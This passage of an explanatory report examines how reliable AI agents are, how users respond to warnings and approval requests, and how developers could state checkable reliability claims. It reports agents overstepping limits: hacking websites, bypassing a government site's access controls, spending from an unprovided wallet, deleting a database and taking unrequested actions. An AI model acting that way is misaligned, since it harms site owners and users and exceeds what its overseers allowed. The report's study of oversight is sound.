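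The 46% average therefore describes neither kind of work well. It also depends on which tasks researchers chose to delegate. They have little reason to give an agent a task they expect it to fail, so the rate for all two-to-four-hour research tasks could be lower. But researchers probably delegate harder work as agents improve, in which case the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement.

These agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly three hours, while METR's 50% time horizon for the best public models is up to 27 hours, or nine times as long. Much of the gap could arise because the two estimates are based on people with different familiarity with the code. Newcomers to METR's own code took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to the time its own experienced researchers would need, a ninefold difference is about what one would expect.

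AI models can complete many test tasks without helping people work faster. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models could then resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR considers this slightly less surprising now that it knows how often maintainers would reject code that passes the tests. Today's models are much better, so the slowdown may well have disappeared.

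Epoch's charts and OpenAI's research tasks are evidence from real use, but both organizations specialize in AI. Their staff probably know better than most customers which jobs to delegate and how to spot a bad result.

### Work that agents do as well as people

Agents now match or beat skilled people at some kinds of work, including most of METR's coding and optimization tasks. In Epoch's November round, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would, according to Hong. On the Remote Labor Index, human judges rated 15.8% of Fable 5's projects at least as good as a professional's.

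It is hard to predict which jobs those will be. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on freelance projects that took professionals longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this unevenness "jaggedness" and argue that researchers should measure it directly.

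More time and money would probably not have closed the gap on the other projects. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also had a second agent criticize the work until that agent found nothing more to fix or the budget ran out.

### Rare failures and their cost

An average success rate doesn't show how much each failure costs. Suppose two agents each fail at ten jobs in 1,000. Each of the first agent's failures costs $20 to fix, for a total of $200. The second agent's failures usually cost $20 too, but one failure in a hundred costs $50,000, so its average cost is about $5,200 per 1,000 jobs. A test of 1,000 jobs would probably not reveal the difference, because it would have about a 90% chance of including no $50,000 failures.

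The two best-known agent mistakes of 2025, Operator's unauthorized purchase and the Replit assistant's deletion of a database, differed in severity in the same way.

OpenAI's disclosures include more serious cases. The company set up a page for reports of misbehaving agents after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In September it published the first six incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the page listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

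In a case that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the wallet to make a payment so it could finish a task. The question of permission came up in the model's written reasoning before it went ahead.

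One incident is enough to show that an agent can cause a kind of harm, just as one success is enough to show capability. But OpenAI's list of 19 incidents doesn't give the number of runs they came from, so readers can't tell how often such incidents happen. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if there were a million runs, and about one in 53 million if there were a billion.

The count of incidents is also incomplete. OpenAI added four cases in October, three of which it had learned of only months after they happened. Reuters exposed an undisclosed incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Outside researchers found other undisclosed attacks, including some on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents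 hacking websites*). By September 26, OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity," according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), though a single incident can affect several organizations.

Some of the incidents occurred while OpenAI was training or testing models, so their rate depends on how many training and test runs gave an agent similar access, not on the number of users. A customer's risk depends on runs of the finished product, with its safeguards in place. Counting runs in which the agent had no permission to make payments would make the rate of payment incidents look too low.

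Trends in the count are just as hard to interpret. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June. Agents may have behaved better afterward, or OpenAI may not have found the later cases yet. The company has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which could raise the number of incidents it finds even if agents misbehave less often.

### Is the gap closing?

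Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thinks the remaining gap is small. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He finds that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. Epoch's results partly support this. The models it tested often failed at judgment and selection, but GPT-6 Astra's badly chosen output limit was a fairly simple error.

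Agents are getting better at real work as well as on tests. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, and success on OpenAI's research tasks doubled in seven months.

Test scores and performance on real work can both rise while the gap between them stays the same, so gains in both don't show that the scores have become a better guide to real work. METR found that automatic scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, which would mean the gap was growing. But that finding is uncertain, because the difference in growth was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

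The gap between scores on any one test and success at real work also has to shrink eventually, because the scores can't pass 100% while success at real work continues to rise. Researchers then replace the test with a harder one, on which agents score poorly again. A low score on a new benchmark is therefore weak evidence that agents have stopped improving at ordinary work. Scores near the maximum on an old benchmark are also only weak evidence that agents can do a job.

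Whether agents are good enough depends heavily on the standard. In an MIT study described by Fortune (2026), late-2025 models produced "minimally sufficient" work, meaning usable without edits, in about 65% of tasks. When the researchers required "superior" work, the chance of success never exceeded 50% at any task length. In Epoch's data center task, the two Claude models reached a contractor's level but not an employee's. A company that had been paying a contractor for that analysis could reasonably conclude that the gap had closed.

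It also matters whether a person reviews the work. Suppose a task takes a person t hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking the result takes r hours. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, they spend an average of r + (1 − p)t hours per task. Delegating saves them time when r is less than p × t.

For a three-hour task at OpenAI's average success rate of 46%, the person saves time if checking the agent's work takes less than about 83 minutes. The limit is 45 minutes at the 25% rate for serving code, and about 2 hours and 22 minutes at the 79% rate for monitoring training runs. This assumes that the reviewer catches every failure and that a failed attempt does no damage. Under those conditions, an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth using, but if nobody reviews its work, it leaves more than half of its tasks unfinished or wrong.

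## Whether warnings change how people use agents

Developers tell users to review an agent's work, but the advice helps only if people follow it. Experiments suggest that people respond to a warning about a particular answer, but soon pay less attention to agents' repeated approval requests.

### What a warning can accomplish

A warning could lower a user's trust in everything an agent produces, lead the user to check the outputs most likely to be wrong, or keep the user from giving the agent unsuitable tasks. The last two effects improve decisions, but lowering trust in everything usually doesn't, because users then reject good work along with bad.

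Suppose an agent gives 100 answers and 25 are wrong. A user who distrusts them all and throws out half at random still has a 25% error rate among the rest. Throwing out the answers the agent is least confident in works better, but it still loses many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

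A distrustful user could check everything, but that might take longer than doing the work themselves. The amount of checking needed can differ a lot between systems that are almost equally accurate. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

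### Warnings about particular answers

Some of the best experiments on stated uncertainty use question answering rather than agents. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from three older models, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence, which participants couldn't see, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Participants' estimates scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors.

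The researchers also had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants were more confident when the wording was more confident. To simulate a model whose wording reflects its uncertainty, they kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because most participants didn't know the subjects well enough to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. When they overruled a model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

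In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on only four of the questions. For one group, a random half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI 75% of the time, compared with 81% for a group that saw no hedges. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 64% for the group without hedges and 74% for people who saw no AI answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but" had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

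The hedges were random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They helped by reducing trust in an AI that was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by three percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about eight when the AI was wrong. At those rates, random hedging would help only if the AI was right less than about three quarters of the time. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that a blanket warning, if people heeded it, could make them worse at using a fairly accurate agent.

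The hedges led people to check answers more often. Participants in the first-person group searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. A few participants thought the AI was hedging to avoid responsibility for mistakes, which critics also suspect developers of doing with product warnings. Microsoft recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance but cautions that measures against overreliance can backfire, so developers should test them with real users.

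Hedges can direct users to the work that most needs checking only if the agent's confidence helps predict whether that work is correct. On finished software repairs, its confidence predicted this barely better than chance, so hedges based on it would be almost as arbitrary as the random ones in this experiment.

### Checking an agent's work

Reviewing an agent's work is harder than judging a short answer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. They set up the agent to write correct code for two tasks and code that visibly failed an automatic check for two others. For the remaining two, the code passed the check but had a hidden defect, such as mishandling an unusual case.

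The instructions told all participants that passing the check did not prove the code correct, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. The experiment can't show how much the notice helped, since everyone received it, but it was clearly not enough. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that professional developers also treat test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct.

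Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A warning to "review the output" is therefore of limited use to people who couldn't have done the task themselves, who may have the most reason to delegate it.

A visible failure worked as a warning, but apparently only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

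Feedback on the participants' own work may have helped more. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice could explain some of the increase. They were about as confident as before, including when they were wrong.

None of these experiments tested whether a warning keeps people from giving an agent an unsuitable task. People do seem to adjust to the stakes without a warning. In preliminary interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, regular AI users (12 were interviewed) reported checking less when the work was unimportant or they were in a hurry. One interviewee would not use AI output directly for high-priority work. Such users may therefore learn little from advice to avoid high-stakes tasks. They are less likely to know which ordinary-looking tasks an agent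 tends to get wrong.

### Approval requests

An approval request warns the user just before the agent acts, when the user can still stop it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 91% of the relevant actions in a test. Among critical actions, the rate was 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. OpenAI considered 91% an underestimate because of flaws in the test. These figures don't show whether users would read the requests.

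Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command during a coding session and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) rejected the command.

When users approve most requests, having the agent ask more often prevents few additional dangerous actions. If an agent asks before 91% of dangerous actions and its user rejects 13.6% of those requests, about 12% of the dangerous actions are stopped. If the agent asked every time, that share would rise only to 13.6%.

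One cause is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps happening without consequence. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves everything unread makes the right choice 999 times out of 1,000. A user who spent ten seconds reading each request would need almost three hours, on average, to catch one dangerous command. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

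Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure is weaker evidence of habituation, because most requests are probably safe and a careful user would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, perhaps because they read plans more closely than permission requests or because plans more often need changes.

Reducing the number of requests doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

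| How the agent got permission | Average number of requests | Share of requests for unrequested actions that users approved |
|---|---|---|
| User decided on every action | 18 | 40% |
| AI model passed some actions to the user | 10 | 46% |
| User set rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

People in the last group could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually approved the action when prompted. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions. All three groups reported feeling in control.

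Some approvals may have been sensible, since a traveler might welcome an unrequested call to confirm a flight. The actions had no real consequences. Yan also recruited part of the rule-setting group later, so assignment to groups was not fully random. The experiment doesn't explain why people who had set rules approved more.

Even an attentive user can't judge a request that doesn't explain what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of those cases and uninformative requests in 31. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

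### How users grant more autonomy

Many users eventually stop approving actions one at a time. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposted Anthropic's study. This suggests that they had switched from approving each action to watching the agent and stopping it if something looked wrong. But we would expect some increase anyway, because users who no longer get approval requests have to interrupt the agent to stop an action.

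Anthropic cautions that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may have changed the setting to suit a preference they already had. People who disliked the agent's work probably quit before reaching 750 sessions, which would make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody's trust had grown. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests because of fatigue or time pressure, so frequent approval does not necessarily indicate trust.

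In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In this mode, an automated classifier allows or blocks actions in place of the user. In the experiment with planted commands, the classifier blocked 89% of them, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article about the coding tool Cursor, Gomes and McPeak likewise argue that people stop reading carefully after enough requests.

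Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, Claude had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it missed 11% of the planted commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

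The comparison also depends on how careful the human is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. It says auto mode could be a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

### Learning or complacency

Growing trust can be reasonable. Someone who has seen an agent do a job well many times has good reason to check it less, and a developer's warning about an earlier model may not apply to a much better one.

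*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for open-source projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

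Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern better than learning, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. Approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the calendar date, so improving agents are less likely to explain the whole change. Reviewers may still have learned what the agents do well as they gained experience. The study didn't measure code quality over time, so it can't establish why approval rose.

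An agent's good results justify checking less, but only for mistakes common enough to have shown up by now. A user who has seen 50 actions without a problem has learned almost nothing about whether the agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 actions. The agent's record may also be worse than it looks, because a user who misses a defect counts the task as a success.

To tell learning from complacency, researchers would need to track how often users approve good actions and how often they approve bad ones as they gain experience. Someone who has learned approves more of the good actions and still rejects the bad ones, while someone who has become complacent approves more of both. Researchers could also switch users to a less reliable agent or a new kind of task and see whether they start checking again. For code, they could count the defects found later in approved changes.

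Anthropic's experiment comes closest to testing this, and it suggests complacency. Testers rejected the planted command less often later in a session, even though it was clearly dangerous regardless of how well the agent had behaved before. But they worked in a test environment and may have learned, correctly, that nothing they approved there could do much damage. Anthropic changed only the text of the request and never ran the dangerous command, so researchers could safely repeat the experiment with consenting developers working on their own projects.

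## What an accurate public statement about reliability contains

The warning that an agent "can make mistakes" is true whether the agent fails once a year or on every other task. No result could contradict it, and users can't tell from it how much checking to do. Vague praise has the same problem. People don't take a slogan like "built to handle everything" literally, so one failure doesn't refute it, and it is unclear what result would.

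Words such as "rarely" and "usually" are less informative than they seem, because people can take the same word to mean different odds. In 1964 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent wrote that a group of his colleagues had agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked them what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

### Closing the loopholes

Suppose a developer claims that its agent "gets 95% of invoices right", and a customer finds mistakes in five of the first 20. The developer could answer that the customer was using last month's version, that the 95% applied to simple invoices, or that the five mistakes were only in formatting. The claim doesn't rule out any of these answers, so the customer can't show it was false.

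To make a reliability claim checkable, the developer has to define in advance what it covers. The statement should name the product, its version and the date of the test, not just the model, because the scaffold and permissions also affect how often an agent fails. It should also describe the type of task and how long it takes a skilled person, since success rates fall as tasks get longer.

A developer should state who judged an agent's work and what they required, because the success rate can depend as much on the standard as on the agent. The Center for AI Safety's human judges accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's freelance projects and its AI judge accepted 17.9%, so a developer could quote either number for the same agent.

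It should also disclose any human help. If testers answered the agent's questions or corrected a date halfway through, the result reflects their work as well as the agent's. It should give the number of different tasks and the number of runs of each, because succeeding once in eight attempts is a much weaker result than succeeding in all eight.

Even a precise success rate doesn't show what happened when the agent failed. A customer also needs to know how many failures cost money, exposed private information or had effects that nobody could undo. Finally, the developer should list important conditions it didn't test. For example, if it switched payments off during the test, the fact that the agent made no wrong payments isn't evidence that it handles money safely.

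### How much a test can show

The developer also needs to state how uncertain its result is. If an agent succeeds in 19 of 20 independent runs, its observed success rate is 95%, but agents with quite different true rates could easily produce the same result.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the data. Its lower end is the rate p at which an agent would get 19 or more successes only 2.5% of the time:

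20p^19(1 − p) + p^20 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.751.

The upper end is the rate at which an agent would get 19 or fewer successes only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p^20 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.999.

The interval therefore runs from about 75% to 99.9%. An agent at the bottom of that range fails one job in four, and an agent at the top fails about one in 800. If the agent had instead succeeded in 950 of 1,000 runs, the observed rate would still be 95%, but the interval would run only from 93.5% to 96.3%.

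A perfect record also leaves some uncertainty. If an agent fails with probability q, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. OpenAI's Dots made no mistakes on 151 tasks with misleading hints, but their true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 2%.

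The next table shows how many runs a developer needs to support a claim with 95% confidence.

| Claimed reliability | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

An agent that barely meets the standard will probably fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. An agent that fails one time in 10,000 has a 74% chance. To be fairly sure of passing, a developer therefore needs either an agent that fails about a tenth as often as claimed or a larger test that allows a few failures.

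These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose a developer runs 300 tasks ten times each, for 3,000 runs in total. If the agent always gets the same result on a given task, the repeats add no information about how it would do on new tasks. The developer really has 300 results, and a perfect record supports only 99% reliability. In general, n runs with m attempts per task are worth roughly

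n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Here ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. At ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 545.

The interval also accounts only for sampling error. If the test tasks are easier than customers' work, or the judge is too lenient, the reliability estimate will be too high, and running more tests will narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

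### Two statements rewritten

The statements below describe an imaginary agent, and every number in them is invented. The first replaces a typical vague warning: "This agent can make mistakes. Review consequential work."

> In November 2026 we gave version 3.1 of our agent one invoicing job from each of 600 small firms. These jobs take a bookkeeper 5 to 20 minutes. The agent had one attempt at each and no help. The firms' bookkeepers would have sent 552 of the invoices unchanged (92%, with a 95% interval of 90% to 94%). Of the other 48, 39 had formatting errors, eight had the wrong amount and one named the wrong customer. We did not test foreign currencies or handwritten receipts. We recommend checking the amount and the customer before sending an invoice.

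Few users would read all of this, but the developer could put a shorter version next to the "send" button: "About one invoice in 12 needs correcting. About one in 70 has the wrong amount or customer, so check both." Even someone who knows little about bookkeeping can follow that advice.

The developer should not claim that the wrong-customer error happens "once in 600 invoices". With only one case in 600, the true rate could be nearly one in 100.

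The second statement replaces an inflated claim: "Our agent handles your office work from start to finish."

> In October 2026 we tested version 3.1 on 400 tasks drawn at random from customers' past requests. Office managers judged whether each result was ready to use. On its first attempt, the agent completed 186 of 200 tasks that take a person under 30 minutes (93%, with a 95% interval of 89% to 96%) and 126 of 200 that take two to four hours (63%, interval 56% to 70%). We then gave it four more attempts at each longer task. It succeeded all five times on 82 of them (41%). Testers answered the agent's questions but did not correct its work. In three of the 1,200 runs, it changed a file unrelated to the task. We switched payments off and did not test jobs longer than four hours.

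This statement still advertises the agent well for short tasks. Customers with longer tasks learn from it to expect failures and not to assume that an agent that succeeded once will succeed again.

### What developers publish now

System cards have some of these elements. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives 95% intervals for a test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It also says it tested the model on deliberately difficult conversations without the product's additional safeguards.

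OpenAI published the card on September 3, 2026, and has kept a dated log of changes. On September 9 it added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". On September 22 it corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. Anyone who had quoted those results can learn from the log that they changed, but the entry doesn't give the old values, so a new reader can't tell how large the error was.

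The way the card presents results can also hide their importance. OpenAI reports that resistance to one kind of prompt injection "climbed from 96.23% to 99.79%". This means failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 480, but the gain sounds small when reported as a success rate. For agents that usually succeed, failure rates are easier to understand than success rates.

Most developers disclose far less than OpenAI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as test results and known incidents, and found nothing in 135 of the 240 cases.

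Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 agents had no information about outside testing. Nine agents had scores on capability benchmarks. Only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than the underlying model: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, these were also the only four of the 13 most autonomous agents whose developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent.

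Developers sometimes announce a test without its results. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, had a security firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the findings. It can also be hard to say who should report a success rate. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplies the software around them, and business customers configure the finished agents. Staufer and colleagues argue that dividing the work this way makes agents difficult to evaluate because no company controls or sees the whole system.

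The index is a limited measure of developers' candor. The researchers used public information and did not test the agents, so they may have missed evaluations that companies share privately with customers. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index also predates Dots, Claude Cowork and Claude Duet. Finally, safety disclosures differ from reliability figures, because a developer could report in detail on bioweapons risks without reporting how often its agent gets an invoice wrong.

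Reliability reporting is more mature for driverless cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage without a human driver, its crash counts by severity, and a comparison with human drivers in the same cities. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would be expected to have. The 95% interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. US regulators require companies to report many crashes, so outsiders can partly check Waymo's count.

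Rare events are hard to measure even with that much driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This figure also follows from the rule of three.

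Developers of agents can't simply copy this system. A mile is a natural unit of exposure and a crash is usually obvious, whereas agents' tasks vary enormously and a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed for months. But developers could divide incidents by exposure. OpenAI, for example, could publish the number of unauthorized payments per million runs in which an agent had permission to pay.

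### The law on accuracy claims

The European Union has the most detailed requirements. Article 15 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to state, in the instructions for use, how accurate the systems are and which metrics were used to measure this (European Commission, *Article 15*). High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, but a general office agent is not high-risk just because it makes mistakes.

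The European Commission's *Article 13* covers much of what a checkable claim needs. It requires a system's instructions to state the intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect, known circumstances that may affect that accuracy, and the human oversight measures. Providers must also describe any planned changes in performance. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear".

Neither article explicitly requires providers to state the number of test runs or a confidence interval, so a provider might declare 95% accuracy from 20 tests. The articles also don't specify how to measure the accuracy of an agent that takes many steps. The instructions go to organizations that use a system, and those organizations may not pass them on to the people it affects.

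The EU amended the law in 2026 to postpone these duties, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for most listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October, European standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others are ready, providers won't have an official method for calculating the accuracy they declare.

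The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the type of claim, the cost of getting the evidence, and the consequences if the claim is false.

The FTC applied this rule to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado advertised over 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or adjusted the underlying model only for academic writing, although customers mostly submitted marketing text. On nonacademic AI-generated text, the model was right about 53% of the time, which an FTC official compared to a coin toss.

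The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". As proposed, it also required the company to post a description of that evidence within a day of making a claim. The FTC approved the final order 3 to 0. The law firm FKKS gives the approval date as August 28, 2025.

The timeliness requirement seems especially relevant to agents, since developers replace the underlying models so often. But the order binds only Workado, and the case ended in a settlement, so no court decided how much evidence is enough. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note by the law firm Crowell, observed that standards for evidence about AI performance were still developing.

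The FTC has continued to bring such cases. In August 2026, it finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegedly false claims about an AI marketing service (FTC, 2026). A month later, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that businesses can't abdicate responsibility when their AI agents do something wrong (PYMNTS, *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*, 2026).

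The FTC has also proposed a policy on the accuracy of models' answers. It warned that companies might deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected that the government should not make itself the arbiter of truth. Companies have a duty to support a claim such as "98% accurate" regardless of how that dispute is resolved.

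Texas's September 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies is closer to a model for statements about reliability. The company sold hospitals a system that summarizes patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to define any such metric it advertises and explain how it calculated it, under terms intended to last five years.

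By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe hallucination to support its figure, and someone would have had to check each summary closely enough to notice one. The settlement doesn't set a minimum number of tests, but a customer who knows how a company calculated its rate can ask whether it ran enough.

Under American law, a company needs evidence to claim that a product is "98% accurate" but generally not to call it "remarkably capable", because no one can test such vague praise. The less informative statement may therefore be legally safer.

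### Reliability thresholds

A developer could also commit to a minimum level of reliability and release an agent only after it reaches that level. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues proposed such thresholds to a US government standards center. They recommended separate thresholds for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with stricter ones for an agent that handles money than for an internal research assistant. They also recommended retesting agents regularly, because a newer model is not always more reliable.

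Some other industries already have reliability thresholds. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard whose strictest level requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be less than one in 100,000. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

It would be very hard to show by testing alone that an agent meets such a threshold. Supporting 99.999% reliability, the top of the Princeton researchers' range for high-stakes unsupervised work, would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. Their protocol of five runs per task, applied to 165 tasks, produces 825 runs. Even if all were independent and successful, they would support only about 99.6% reliability.

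Aviation has the same problem, since nobody can fly a new aircraft for 3 billion hours before approving it. Engineers instead test components separately, add backups, and calculate how often everything would fail together. Agent developers could try something similar. If an agent attempts a wrong payment in one run in 1,000, and a separate check misses one in 100 of those wrong payments, about one run in 100,000 ends in a wrong payment.

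To confirm this with 3,000 runs of the agent and 300 tests of the check, the developer would need 300 mistakes for the check to catch. If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, collecting that many real mistakes would take about 300,000 runs. The developer would have to plant artificial ones, which may be easier to catch. Developers can realistically test thresholds of about 99% directly. For rarer and more serious failures, limits on spending and the ability to undo an action may be more dependable than a very high claimed success rate.

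### Understating reliability

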